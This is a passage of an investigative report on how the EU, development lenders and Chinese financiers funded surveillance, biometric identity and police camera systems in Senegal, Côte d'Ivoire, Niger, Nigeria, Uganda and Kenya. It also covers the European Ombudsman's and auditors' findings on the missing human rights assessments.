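The project did include a data protection study, which could have served as the missing safeguard, but Privacy International says the study recommended weakening Senegal's own law. That law required anyone processing biometric data to get permission from the national data protection authority. The study proposed a lower standard and simpler formalities for those who process personal data, and it did not treat biometric data as sensitive. This is the complainants' reading of a document they were contesting, and a recommendation does not itself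 change the law. If they read it correctly, the donor paid for advice to remove a limit that Senegal already had.

Outsiders have struggled to find out how far the work got. In December 2022 an applicant asked the European Commission for the project's contracts, monitoring reports and data protection papers. The Commission identified 33 documents, of which seven were already public or released in full, 13 were released in part and 13 were withheld. The applicant appealed in May 2023 and, after getting no answer, complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission reached its final decision in September 2024, 21 months after the request. It released the progress reports with redactions to protect Civipol's methods and withheld the financial reports, arguing that competitors for future grants could copy them. The project, known locally as Nekkal, has trained registry staff and helped digitise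 registers, but this is little evidence of how complete the biometric file is.

In Côte d'Ivoire, the EU Trust Fund for Africa's €30 million *Contrat de réforme sectorielle / Appui à la réforme de l'état civil* sets aside €25 million for budget support, paid directly to the government, and €5 million for a service contract with Civipol. According to Privacy International, the project's justification included making it easier to identify Ivorians in Europe and organise their return.

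Côte d'Ivoire signed an agreement with another supplier, the Belgian firm Semlex, to develop and operate the biometric national register of persons, with at least 36 million identity cards to follow, Ecofin Agency reported. ID4Africa's *Country Playbook* (2026), a presentation on the country for an identity industry conference, reports that by 2026 the government had set up the register, issued the biometric card on a massive scale and was linking the system to public and private services. It cites a birth registration rate of only 57.6 per cent as one reason for the reform.

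That division of labour affects what the EU can fairly be blamed for. The Commission told Privacy International in June 2020 that its civil registration programmes "do not provide equipment for identification", and the Semlex contract is consistent with that. But eight months earlier the Commission had written that it was helping Mali, Senegal, Cabo Verde, Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire to roll out a secure civil registry and a "biometric database for identity and travel documents". A donor that improves the birth records, advises on the law and supports the government's budget has some responsibility for the biometric register this work supports, even if someone else supplies the scanners.

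### The Commission's defence

Privacy International spent two years asking EU bodies for any human rights risk assessments they had done before providing surveillance equipment or training. In October 2019 the Commission replied that it had "no obligation or need" to assess the data protection impact of the Trust Fund's projects. Its department for neighbouring countries, which had paid for a wiretapping system in Bosnia and Herzegovina, said that the contract covered only the purchase and that the Bosnian authorities were responsible for compliance with data protection law.

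In October 2021 the six organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration by EU bodies and can recommend but not impose changes. In her letter opening the inquiry (European Ombudsman 2021), she asked the Commission whether it carried out human rights assessments before supporting such projects, and what else it did to protect rights.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, dated 28 November 2022, records the Commission's answer. A human rights impact assessment is a study of the harm a project could do to people's rights and of ways to prevent it. The Commission said that no rule required it to make one before approving a project, but that it considered rights throughout. It said that its civil registration projects began with an analysis of the country's law, and that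 its recommendations for new laws followed EU standards. It added that experts reviewed every action document before donor governments voted on it. According to the Commission, national governments had the main responsibility for respecting rights, and it could suspend funding if they failed to do so.

It also said that it could not require a partner country to put full EU-standard legislation in place before it supplied tools such as database software, and that the fund had no mandate to monitor how the country used the tools after a project ended.

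The first limit is reasonable up to a point. EU data protection law is among the strictest in the world, and a country that had to match it before getting a working birth register might wait a decade, leaving children without certificates. But the Commission could have set a less demanding condition than full EU standards, such as a working regulator or a court order for each wiretap. It could also have required more before handing over an IMSI catcher than before digitising birth certificates. Elsewhere the EU does require legal changes first, as with accession for Serbia and visa-free travel for Georgia, but in those cases it has a much larger reward to offer.

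A donor that deals only with the police can attach a condition that the police cannot meet. According to a progress report on WAPIS, an EU-funded police database for West Africa, some participating countries had no data protection law. The police forces involved had little influence over the ministries responsible for passing one.

The second limit is harder to defend, since the Commission wrote the fund's rules with its donors. It also weakens the promise to suspend funding. O'Reilly called suspension a reactive measure and doubted that it was possible for projects that transferred technology or skills.

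### What the Ombudsman found

O'Reilly's staff reviewed the action documents of 20 projects, including those in Niger, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. The risk sections dealt mostly with logistics and with whether the project would succeed. Only three of the 20 named a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a remedy for it. From the European Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents* (2022), which lists the projects, these were:

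- a regional operational centre in the Horn of Africa, whose drafters foresaw that someone might misuse the data;
- a pilot project to digitise birth registration in Guinea;
- a project to protect refugees and vulnerable migrants in Sudan.

None of the projects in Niger, Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire was among them. One document, for a migration programme in the Horn of Africa, listed "assessing human rights risks" as the way to address those risks. Another called for an impact assessment but scheduled it for after approval.

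The Guinean and Sudanese documents succeeded partly because of their layout. Their drafters had divided the risks into categories or given human rights a separate section, and then had to fill these in. This suggests that a better form would have improved the other documents with little extra effort, and that the short documents were long enough for the purpose.

The European Ombudsman also found no evidence that officials had consulted civil society in the countries concerned, and doubted that anyone could properly evaluate a country's data protection law in the time available. She found it unclear whether a project could go ahead before the country had made the legal changes the EU recommended. She criticised the fund for leaving human rights risks out of its published risk register.

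She concluded that the Commission could not show that its measures ensured a coherent and structured approach to assessing rights, and called this a serious shortcoming. She suggested that guidelines for future trust fund projects should require a rights assessment, with remedies, as a separate document or a distinct section of the action document.

Campaigners called the decision a landmark, and the title of Privacy International's *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights* somewhat overstated it. O'Reilly relied on the principle of good administration, under which an institution should inform itself properly before it acts. She wrote that the question before her was not whether the EU should have transferred the surveillance capabilities, and she did not find that any recipient had misused them or that EU law required an impact assessment. The complainants had also asked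 her to rule that the failure was maladministration, as she had done in 2015 when the Commission refused to assess a trade deal with Vietnam, but she instead found shortcomings, made a suggestion and closed the case.

The suggested rule for future trust fund projects came too late for this fund, which had stopped signing contracts for new operations in December 2021, eleven months before the decision. The EU has since channelled similar spending through its regular development budget, which is not a trust fund. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group and one of the complainants, welcomed the decision but said that a few revised templates could not ensure accountability.

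### Frontex, the diplomatic service and police training

The Commission does not appear to have published a formal reply to the suggestion. Two parallel inquiries into Frontex (the EU's border agency) and the European External Action Service (its diplomatic service) produced more visible results.

In March 2022, Privacy International asked Frontex what checks it made before helping foreign border forces, and Frontex did not answer. During the European Ombudsman's inquiry, Frontex produced a due diligence procedure that its fundamental rights officer, an in-house monitor, uses to assess cooperation with other countries. In the December 2023 *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed*, the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, accepted the officer's assessments as an alternative to a separate impact assessment because they described the rights situation and recommended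 remedies. She asked Frontex to publish the procedure, which it had classified as confidential. She also wanted an assessment before surveillance techniques went to any country with a poor human rights record. Until November 2022, the officer had not assessed any of the "risk analysis cells" in African countries, where analysts trained by Frontex collect data on cross-border crime.

The diplomatic service runs EU civilian missions abroad, including one that trained security forces in Niger. The service's case ended the same way in November 2023. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, O'Reilly was prepared to accept the service's due diligence process in place of an impact assessment if the service improved it. Her suggestions included assessing the effect on rights at every stage of an activity and adding data protection provisions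 for meetings where missions share information.

The complaint's most striking evidence concerned a fourth body, CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, but it led to no separate inquiry. In April 2019, during huge protests in Algeria, CEPOL taught 20 members of the country's National Gendarmerie to gather intelligence with fake social media profiles. Trainers told them to buy a different SIM card for each account and to post outside working hours. Pro-government fake accounts later spread propaganda and reported activists to the platforms, though Privacy International found no indication that the trainees ran those accounts. CEPOL's course in Morocco covered extracting data from phones with Cellebrite's UFED and a similar Swedish tool.

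### What the auditors found in 2024

The European Court of Auditors published its report in September 2024, nearly two years after the Ombudsman's decision. The auditors examined 16 projects, visited five countries and surveyed 176 staff at EU delegations, of whom 91 replied. Their findings cover the fund up to the end of 2023, so they mostly describe projects the Commission had approved before O'Reilly asked for changes.

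The risk sections looked much the same whether a project created jobs or equipped border guards. Five action documents in the sample covered border or security work in very unstable areas. Two mentioned no human rights risks, and the other three mentioned only a few.

Under the action document for a border project in Libya, Italian officers were to check how the Libyans used boats and vehicles, and strict criteria were to govern which officials could take part. The auditors found insufficient evidence that either had happened since the project began in 2018. They also read 58 reports that EU staff wrote after visiting projects, and only one showed a check on whether the project was doing harm.

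Outside consultants began to include human rights in their reviews in 2020, and found no human rights issues in 121 of 130 projects (93 per cent). That figure covers every kind of project, so it is weak evidence about the small number that supplied surveillance equipment. In Libya the Commission hired a contractor to monitor human rights, which it had never done before. The contractor wrote 27 monthly reports, but the Commission had no process for acting on them, and then let nine months pass before signing a new contract.

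Ten of the staff who answered the auditors' survey said they had reported allegations of human rights violations to colleagues, but headquarters had a record of one. Nearly three quarters of respondents had received no guidance on how to report such allegations, and the Commission kept no central register.

All the financing agreements allowed the EU to suspend a project if it formally identified a violation. The Commission told the auditors that it would suspend support if spending had a direct link to an alleged violation, but could not show them a formal assessment of any allegation. It described situations in Libya that would lead it to suspend certain activities. The auditors found clear indications that one of these had occurred, yet the Commission suspended nothing, because it judged that support had to continue to save lives and relieve migrants' suffering. This is a serious argument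 for continuing to supply food or medicine, but a weaker one for coastguard equipment. A donor that cannot separate the two kinds of aid will find it very difficult to carry out a threat to suspend support.

The Commission could go further, as it did in one contract. Partway through the project, officials added a clause that made delivery of equipment conditional on respect for human rights. The clause did not cover equipment already handed over, and the Commission did not use it systematically in other security and border projects.

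The auditors recommended that the Commission assess rights risks for each future project, turn the remedies into specific activities, and record every allegation and its reason for suspending or continuing support. They set a deadline of the end of 2025. Much of this repeats what O'Reilly had suggested in 2022, but the auditors' recommendations apply to all future development aid, not only to trust funds.

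### New money for border policing

The fund has closed to new operations, but the spending has continued. The Neighbourhood, Development and International Cooperation Instrument, the EU's main foreign aid budget since 2021, has largely replaced it and aims to spend 10 per cent on migration and displacement. In Senegal, the instrument funds a €34.75 million programme against migrant smuggling and other crime, which began in December 2023. The programme is planned to last five years, according to EEAS's *The Joint Operational Programme*, so it should run until late 2028. Civipol manages it with the Spanish agency, and its partners include the police, the gendarmerie and customs. Its stated aims include protecting victims in a way that respects human rights, but that is not an assessment of what the police might do with new equipment.

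A 2023 agreement with Tunisia was a clearer test of whether the Commission had changed its approach. It promised money for border equipment, training and technical support, amid disturbing reports about how the Tunisian authorities treated migrants. O'Reilly opened an inquiry on her own initiative. The Commission repeatedly maintained that it did not have to make an explicit human rights impact assessment before signing, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission failure to inform public*. It had nevertheless relied on a risk management exercise, but published nothing about it. O'Reilly criticised the secrecy and asked for explicit criteria for suspending the funds. The Commission had therefore done some risk assessment, which is more than the Ombudsman found in most of the trust fund's documents, but outsiders could not judge its quality.

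### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU restricts some of the same technology at home through its 2024 AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has barred police in the EU from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime. As worded, it covers systems sold or used in the EU, and systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU. It does not stop a European company from selling a face recognition system to a foreign police force, or the Commission from paying for one.

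The Act's rule about output used in the EU could matter for returns of migrants. If France sends a migrant's fingerprints to Abidjan, an official there searches the national register, and France uses the answer to deport him, the output is used in the EU. But the Act exempts foreign authorities that work with the EU under law enforcement agreements, provided their country has adequate safeguards for rights, and lawyers could argue about whether a deportation counts as law enforcement. Even in Europe, the ban on live face recognition would not cover most of Niger's equipment, because wiretaps and IMSI catchers do not recognise faces.

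### Niger after the coup

In July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The EU suspended its security cooperation within days because of the coup, not because of how the police had used European equipment. According to Hivos (2026), a Dutch development organisation, the coup's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, now holds legislative power and wide disciplinary powers over judges, and political parties have been dissolved. The complainants had already called Niger's interception law inadequate, and it now depends on courts that answer to the government carrying out the interception.

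The original reason for the equipment has weakened. Niger has decriminalised migrant smuggling, though Fereday (2025) found in *Niger* that border closures and upheaval in the Sahel had kept smuggling below its pre-2015 level. The government has also used counter-terrorism powers against its opponents. In October 2024, Tiani provisionally stripped nine people linked to Bazoum of their nationality under an earlier order that created a database of terrorism suspects, according to *Niger Counterterrorism Decree Targets Political Opponents*. Nothing connects that database to the trust fund, although the fund supported the country's counter-terrorism investigators.

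None of this shows what happened to the drones, the wiretapping centre or the IMSI catcher. The auditors did not visit Niger, and the fund had no mandate to track equipment after a project ended, so its staff were not required to check.

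## Nigeria: a data protection law as a loan condition, and a Chinese-financed camera network

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it could not make a partner country pass full data protection legislation before supplying it with database software. In Nigeria, the EU's own development lender imposed a similar condition. The European Investment Bank joined the World Bank and AFD, the French development agency, in offering $430 million for a national identity system, and it withheld its whole share until Nigeria had a data protection law and a working regulator. The borrower's agency was civilian, so this was development finance rather than police aid, but the biometric database the loans funded also serves Nigeria's security services. Ten years earlier, Nigeria had borrowed nearly as much from China for a police communications and camera network, apparently with no such condition.

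### What Nigeria had to do, and for which money

The National Identity Management Commission (NIMC) takes a person's fingerprints and facial photograph, checks them against those of everyone already registered, and issues a National Identification Number. The World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* (2020), the appraisal for the loan, put coverage at 18 per cent of the population. Nigeria then had no general law on personal data and no regulator to enforce one. The National Assembly had passed a data protection bill in May 2019, after several versions since 2015, but the president declined to sign it because of problems with the text, and drafting had to start again.

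The World Bank offered $115 million, AFD $100 million and the European Investment Bank $215 million. AFD adopted the World Bank's conditions.

| What Nigeria needed | Money that depended on it | When it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data protection law that satisfied the World Bank | First half of the World Bank's payments for new registrations | June 2023 |
| A data protection law and a working, independent regulator | All of the European Investment Bank's $215 million | June 2023 |
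| A registration system that the World Bank judged ready | First half of the World Bank's payments for new registrations | March 2024 |
| Changes to the identity law and its regulations | Second half of the World Bank's payments for new registrations | Law signed June 2026 |

The withheld payments were fees to the public bodies and companies that register people, one for each new number issued. They came out of the $59 million that the World Bank had set aside for building the identity system, so it held back less than that. The project could spend on legal drafting and preparation from the start, and by the end of June 2023 the World Bank had paid out about $40 million. The European Investment Bank had more leverage, because half of the whole budget depended on the law and the regulator.

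### From loan approval to the 2023 Act

The World Bank approved its loan in February 2020, but the agreement took effect only in December 2021. In a June 2024 paper on the project, the Bank counts 22 months of delay and blames the data protection condition, the slow approval of Nigeria's borrowing plan, trouble recruiting staff, and the project office's moves between three government agencies.

In 2022 the government moved responsibility for data protection from its information technology agency to a new Nigeria Data Protection Bureau. The Global CBPR Forum's *Nigeria LOI Annex 1*, a paper in which Nigeria described its privacy system to an international body on data transfers, attributes the change to concern about the regulator's independence and an urgent need to build global trust in the identity project.

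President Bola Tinubu signed the Nigeria Data Protection Act on 13 June 2023, according to DLA Piper's legal guide *Data Protection in Nigeria*. He had been in office for two weeks. The Act turned the bureau into the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The identity project had sponsored the bill, according to IFLR's *Banwo & Ighodalo facilitates enactment of Nigeria’s first data protection law*. The lenders therefore helped pay for the law they required.

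Nigeria might have passed a law without the loan. Parliament had already passed one before, and Banwo & Ighodalo, the law firm that worked on the bill, argued that the weaker regulation Nigeria had used since 2019 did not reassure foreign investors enough. The timing also fits the change of president better than the lenders' terms, which had not changed since 2020. But Nigeria itself linked the new regulator to the identity project, and officials said publicly that the lack of a law was delaying the money. The condition probably did more to bring forward the regulator, and to keep the bill alive after 2019, than to give Nigeria the idea of a law.

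### Registration continued without the law

The condition stopped the lenders from paying for registrations, but NIMC kept registering people. In May 2023, the month before the Act, the outgoing digital economy minister said Nigeria had issued more than 100 million identity numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Agency to engage new Nigerian govt*.

According to the World Bank in December 2024, the project could not pay registration fees until Nigeria had met the conditions, so it gave NIMC equipment and help with procedures for 74 million registrations. Once the conditions were lifted, it paid fees for 22 million of these. A lender that wanted no fingerprints collected without legal protection would have had to make the law a condition of the equipment and of any later payment for earlier registrations.

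Some of that early help did protect people. The project cut the number of data fields that NIMC collects for each person from 86 to 10. This may have done more for privacy than many legal clauses, because nobody can leak or misuse data that NIMC never collects. The project also paid for security audits and tests in which specialists try to break into the system.

Those improvements satisfied the World Bank in March 2024. That month NIMC restricted outside companies' access to its database after a reported breach, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank says Nigeria on track to meet digital ID registration target*. The Data Protection Commission investigated and published a statement on 28 March. The Bank had tested the registration system, but the leak involved a third party. Banks, phone companies and government offices all consult the database, and data can leak through any of them.

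### How far the regulator reaches

The March 2024 investigation is evidence that the commission will look into a state database. It has imposed its large fines on companies, including ₦555.8 million on Nigeria's Fidelity Bank in 2024 and $32.8 million on Meta in 2025. Neither case is much indication of whether it would confront the police.

The Act also gives the regulator fewer duties to enforce against police and security agencies. Section 3 lifts most of the duties on those who handle personal data, including the duty to assess the impact on privacy beforehand, when a competent authority is investigating crime or when the processing is necessary for national security. The general principles and the need for a lawful basis still apply. Exemptions of this kind are common. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also leaves out criminal investigations, though a separate directive covers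 police data. The World Bank had kept the right to reject a law whose "form and substance" did not satisfy it, and it accepted this one.

Officials can also misuse data without relying on an exemption. In 2026 an aide to the minister who runs the capital territory published the voter transfer details of Emeka Ike, who was seeking a seat in the House of Representatives. Miango (2026), in *Personal Data*, reports that the screenshots appeared to come from the electoral commission's administrative portal, which raised the suspicion that an insider had given a third party access. The Act covers this database as well as NIMC's, but three years after it passed, the aide evidently felt safe posting the record under his own name.

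### The identity law of 2026

The lenders' remaining condition concerned the 2007 law that created NIMC. The World Bank wanted changes to the rules on who could register, when a number was compulsory, and how NIMC could share personal data. In June 2024 it expected parliament to pass them by September. Digital Policy Alert's *National Identity Management Commission Act (Repeal and Enactment) Bill 2024* records that parliament passed the bill in May 2025 and that the president signed it on 26 June 2026. The World Bank's loan closes on 31 December 2026, which left six months after the signing to earn the second half of the registration fees.

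A lawyer who has litigated over Nigeria's public databases reviewed the bill for Legalnaija and found several limits on NIMC. Under the bill, NIMC must follow the 2023 Act, use data only for the purpose for which a person gave it, and normally obtain consent before disclosing it. It may not keep data on why a bank or government office asked it to confirm someone's identity. Such a log would gradually become a record of that person's dealings.

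The bill also makes NIMC the store for all biometric data that Nigeria collects to manage identity, and requires it to merge other agencies' identification databases into its own. Agbakoba-Onyejianya and Adeboye, two lawyers writing after the signing, say the law now requires an identity number for passports, voter registration, bank accounts, insurance and consumer credit. The World Bank said it reopened the rules on compulsory use to promote inclusion. But almost half of Nigerians still had no digital identity in late 2024, so a longer list of compulsory uses could exclude the people the Bank meant to include unless they are registered first.

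The police, the domestic intelligence agency (the Department of State Services, or DSS) and the national security adviser's office all have seats on NIMC's new board. The 2007 law barred disclosing data without consent, but made broad exceptions for national security. Agbakoba-Onyejianya and Adeboye could not tell whether the new Act narrows these exceptions, because the government had not published the full text.

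At the signing ceremony, where a World Bank representative was among the witnesses, the interior minister, Olubunmi Tunji-Ojo, said officers had arrested seven known commanders of the jihadist groups Boko Haram and ISWAP at Katsina airport as they returned from Mecca, and had handed them to the DSS, according to the State House's *President Tinubu Signs NIMC Act 2026 into Law*. He credited the link between NIMC's database, the immigration service's records and Interpol. The minister was praising his own system, and few people would object to those arrests, but his account confirms that a register built to help people open bank accounts and collect welfare payments now also helps identify suspects at the border.

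The World Bank's published conditions cover what Nigeria had to enact and build before it received funds. They do not provide for end-use monitoring of the security agencies' searches or require the DSS to get a court order before consulting the database.

### The Abuja camera contract

The camera network predates all of this. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit* dates the contract with ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, to August 2010 and the loan to December of that year. China Eximbank lent 85 per cent of the contract's $470 million cost, and Nigeria paid the rest. The loan had the same 2.5 per cent interest rate and 20-year term as Ghana's later one, but a grace period of seven years instead of five.

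Besides the cameras, ZTE supplied a national radio and data network for the security services, video conferencing between police commands, police databases and an emergency call system. AidData records about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, and mentions no face or number-plate recognition. The 2026 African tally lists 10,000 smart cameras for Nigeria and a cost of $470 million. The cost matches this contract but the number of cameras does not, so the 10,000 must include cameras from other projects or be wrong. Dividing the $470 million by 10,000 therefore does not give a meaningful price per camera.

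The network barely worked. In 2016 Fortune reported that it had achieved almost nothing. According to AidData, the communications system sat idle for years because it cost too much to run. AidData also cites a Nigerian news agency report that vandals and traffic accidents had removed or destroyed virtually all the camera infrastructure. The government announced plans to revive the system in 2018. As of May 2026, the Finance Ministry still had not disclosed how many cameras ZTE had installed, where they were, or whether any of them worked.

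Nigeria has kept repaying the loan. By the end of 2020 it had repaid $92 million of the principal and paid $89 million in interest. About $31 million of the principal falls due each year, and the last payment is due in September 2030, about 17 years after the last recorded equipment delivery.

### Who could ask what happened to the money

Nigeria's House of Representatives investigated the award of the contract in 2011, and in 2014 a federal court ordered the anti-corruption agency to look into it. In December 2019 the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian campaign group, sued under the freedom of information law. The finance minister's side answered that Nigeria was servicing the loan but that the minister could not explain the state of the project. The Ministry of Police Affairs had negotiated the contract, but according to allAfrica's *Court Orders Buhari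 Govt to Account for $460m Loan*, its minister neither filed a response nor sent a lawyer.

SERAP won. On 15 May 2023 Justice Emeka Nwite ordered the government to publish what it had paid, to whom, and what had become of the project. The Finance Ministry answered three years later to the day, after SERAP had begun contempt proceedings. TheNigeriaLawyer reported what its letter disclosed:

- China Eximbank had released the loan in ten instalments between March 2011 and December 2013.
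- Inventories showed 61,970 items delivered out of 68,005, which left 6,035 missing.
- The government had no detailed records of which local subcontractors, if any, received money from the loan.

The lender had therefore paid in full although about 9 per cent of the contract's items were outstanding. SERAP called the reply partial compliance and threatened to continue the contempt case. That month, the House of Representatives was finishing a forensic investigation into why the system collapsed, according to ITEdgeNews' *SERAP demands full disclosure of $460m Abuja CCTV project beneficiaries*.

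On 5 May 2026 a high court ordered SERAP to pay ₦100 million (about $72,000) to two DSS officials who had sued it over its claim that officers unlawfully invaded its Abuja office, according to Human Rights Watch's *Court Judgment Raises Concerns About Civic Freedoms in Nigeria* (2026). The dispute began with SERAP's criticism of the state oil company over petrol prices and did not concern the cameras. But SERAP has done most of the work to make the camera records public, and damages on that scale could make it or others more hesitant to pursue such work.

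### Whether the Chinese loan carried a legal condition

The publicly available records of the Abuja loan mention no condition on privacy, policing or the use of the cameras. The timing makes such a condition very unlikely. China Eximbank had released all the money by December 2013, nearly ten years before Nigeria had a data protection act, so any requirement to pass one would have gone unenforced.

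The terms that do appear in comparable loans protect the lender and its supplier. A loan agreement with Sierra Leone, which AidData files under 2011, names ZTE in its opening clauses as the "Chinese Supplier" of a security information system. In a 2018 loan for its national internet backbone, Nigeria waived its sovereign immunity if the bank had to enforce an arbitration award, except over military and diplomatic assets. Researchers think such clauses are standard in Chinese loan contracts, according to The Diplomat's *Did Nigeria Really Cede Its Sovereignty to China in a Loan Agreement* (2020). The waiver comes from a different project, so the Abuja agreement may have been worded differently.

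### How much the comparison can bear

The two projects are hard to compare. One is a register run by a civilian agency and the other is a police network bought by a police ministry, and a lender may be more likely to think of privacy when it is paying for a database of names. They are also ten years apart. In 2010 the EU had not yet adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and Western lenders asked fewer questions about personal data. If the World Bank had made its loan in the same year as ZTE's contract, the loan might not have carried a privacy condition either.

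In July 2021 the House of Representatives authorised a later loan from China Eximbank for an electronic border system for the immigration service, and AidData dates the loan to that year. Nigeria had signed its agreement with the World Bank five months earlier and would not have a data protection act for another two years. The government could therefore commit itself to a privacy law for one lender and, in the same year, borrow from another for surveillance equipment before it had passed that law.

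The identity project's conditions also did not cover the border system. According to Hivos, the 2026 Act requires NIMC's database to work with the immigration service's, so the safeguards that the World Bank obtained for the register will depend partly on what immigration officers and the DSS do with search results.

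## Uganda and Kenya: Huawei police cameras under different courts

Nigeria's camera network barely worked, so it offers little evidence of how police use a working one. Uganda and Kenya both have working Huawei systems. Both passed a data protection act in 2019, after buying the cameras, and no development lender required either country to pass one before the equipment arrived. The two countries differ mainly in their courts. Kenyan judges have ruled twice against a government identity scheme, while Uganda's government has used legislation to get around its Supreme Court.

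### Two purchases

Uganda bought the cameras after gunmen murdered several people, including a former MP and a former district police commander. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018) describes the loan request that the finance ministry brought to MPs that September. The project would cost $126.2 million. Standard Chartered, a British commercial bank, would lend $104 million, and the government would provide the rest. The request already named Huawei as the contractor. Chinese suppliers therefore do not always come with Chinese loans, although most accounts of African camera networks describe the two together.

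Ugandan police planned for 5,552 cameras and received an early batch of 900, according to Daily Monitor's *CCTV cameras finally arrive*. In August 2019 a police spokesman said the cameras were already bringing "facial recognition and artificial intelligence" into policing, and the force said installation around the capital was about 85 per cent complete, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Bloomberg's *Uganda’s sweeping surveillance state is built on national ID cards* reported in 2024 that the government had never published the contract.

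Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014) describes three attempts to procure a police communications system. The first, a 2002 licence for a police radio network, collapsed when the winning company could not pay the fee. The second, in 2012, was to use Chinese government finance and was open only to Chinese firms. ZTE beat Huawei, but the head of the public service cancelled the award after questions about inflated prices. For the third, in March 2014, the police asked for permission to skip competitive bidding and got it the next day. In May the interior ministry awarded the contract to Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile phone company. Members of the parliamentary security committee learned of this from the press.

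Safaricom then confirmed that Huawei would provide the infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender*. Huawei, which had lost the restricted tender, became a subcontractor in a deal made without a tender. The body of the committee's report mentions Huawei only as a bidder in 2012.

The financing was also unusual, because Safaricom would build the system at its own expense and recover the money later. The price was KSh 14.9 billion (about $165 million), including five years of maintenance, and taxes raised it to KSh 18.8 billion. The state would cover KSh 6.75 billion of this with radio spectrum, which Safaricom wanted for its commercial 4G service, and pay the remaining KSh 12 billion in four yearly instalments after a year's grace. The price with tax is about $208 million at the same exchange rate, which probably explains most of the $219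 million that the 2026 eleven-country study gives for Kenya.

| | Uganda | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | 2018 | November 2014 |
| Price | $126.2 million | about $165 million before tax |
| Finance | $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, the rest from the government | Safaricom, repaid in cash and spectrum |
| Cameras | 5,552 planned, about 5,000 installed | 1,800 planned for Nairobi and Mombasa |
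| On the public record | Price and lender | Price, payment terms and steps of the award |

The Kenyan contract also paid for a separate 4G network, police radios and internet links to police stations.

The Kenyan committee delayed the signing, held eight sittings and watched a demonstration before it approved the deal. The MPs scrutinised the purchase more openly than the police had wanted, but they did so to protect public money. They examined procurement law, the price and the danger of hackers. Their findings do not cover whom the police might watch or how long they could keep footage, and they recommended extending the system to the rest of the country as soon as practicable.

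### Did the cameras reduce crime?

Huawei promoted the Kenyan system at a summit for African buyers. In its announcement, published by wallstreet-online as *Huawei Hosts Safe City Summit in Africa*, Huawei said crime fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas covered, citing the Kenya Police annual report. CSIS compared this with the police's published statistics and found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. Huawei has since removed the claim from its website, according to Coda Story.

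Huawei's 46 per cent figure and the police statistics could both be correct, because Huawei's claim concerned areas with cameras and the police statistics cover whole cities. Crime might have fallen sharply on the streets with cameras and moved elsewhere, which would make the cameras poor value for a city. Only street-level figures could show whether this happened.

Nairobi's crime figures are not clear evidence for or against the cameras. Police recorded 6,732 crimes in 2014 and 7,434 in 2017, a rise of 10 per cent, according to Francois (2020), in *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya*. The city's population grew by about 40 per cent between the 2009 and 2019 censuses, or some 3.4 per cent a year, so reported crimes per resident were about the same in 2017 as in 2014, although critics often treat the rise as proof that the cameras failed. Uhuru, in an essay for the Edgelands Institute, gives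 a total of 6,686 for 2021. That was 14 per cent more than the year before, but slightly less than in 2014, and the city had grown by perhaps a quarter since then. Reported crime also depends on whether victims go to the police and whether officers record the complaint, and a system that connects police stations could change both. A fair test would compare Nairobi with a growing Kenyan city that had no cameras.

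There is even less evidence about the system's effect in Uganda. Police said in 2019 that it would cut crime, but Bloomberg found that official figures do not appear to show a reduction. In June 2026 security forces arrested more than 2,300 people around Kampala in two weeks amid public alarm over kidnappings, robberies and murders, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026).

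Camera footage has helped police in some cases. In June 2021 gunmen fired 56 bullets at the car of Katumba Wamala, then Uganda's works minister, wounding him and killing his daughter. Katumba told MPs in October 2026 that camera footage had helped identify the suspects now on trial (Kimathi 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, told the same hearing that the Huawei cameras worked, apart from some that had broken down. In Nairobi, police used the system during a hotel attack in January 2019 to direct officers and retrace the route of the attackers' vehicle. This account comes from a police officer and a Huawei executive, but it is plausible. Cameras are more useful for identifying people afterwards than for deterring them, and they can be used to identify street protesters in the same way.

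### The allegations against Huawei's staff

In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal (2019) reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officers break into the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition MP whose real name is Robert Kyagulanyi. The account came from senior Ugandan security officials, who described events in 2018:

1. Wine returned from Washington with American backing, and a cyber-surveillance unit at police headquarters got orders to intercept his encrypted communications.
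2. Its six officers spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype with spyware, and failed.
3. They asked for help from Huawei staff who worked in the same offices. After two days the technicians got into a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band.
4. The authorities blocked the street rallies Wine was planning and arrested him with dozens of supporters.

Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate." It said an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had neither the contracts nor the capabilities for such work. SecurityWeek reported that President Yoweri Museveni's spokesman, Don Wanyama, told the news agency AFP that the story was totally false and asked, "Why spy on Bobi Wine?"

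Unnamed officials can exaggerate, and a unit that had failed at its job may have had reasons to say it had foreign help. But the Journal also saw internal police documents that named the engineers, and another government spokesman, Ofwono Opondo, confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with Uganda's police and intelligence agencies. This evidence doesn't establish what the technicians did there. The newspaper has firmer support for its account of what Huawei did in Zambia, where a spokesman for the ruling party said on the record that the telecoms regulator worked with the company to track down people who spread "fake news". Huawei denied doing business with the unit concerned.

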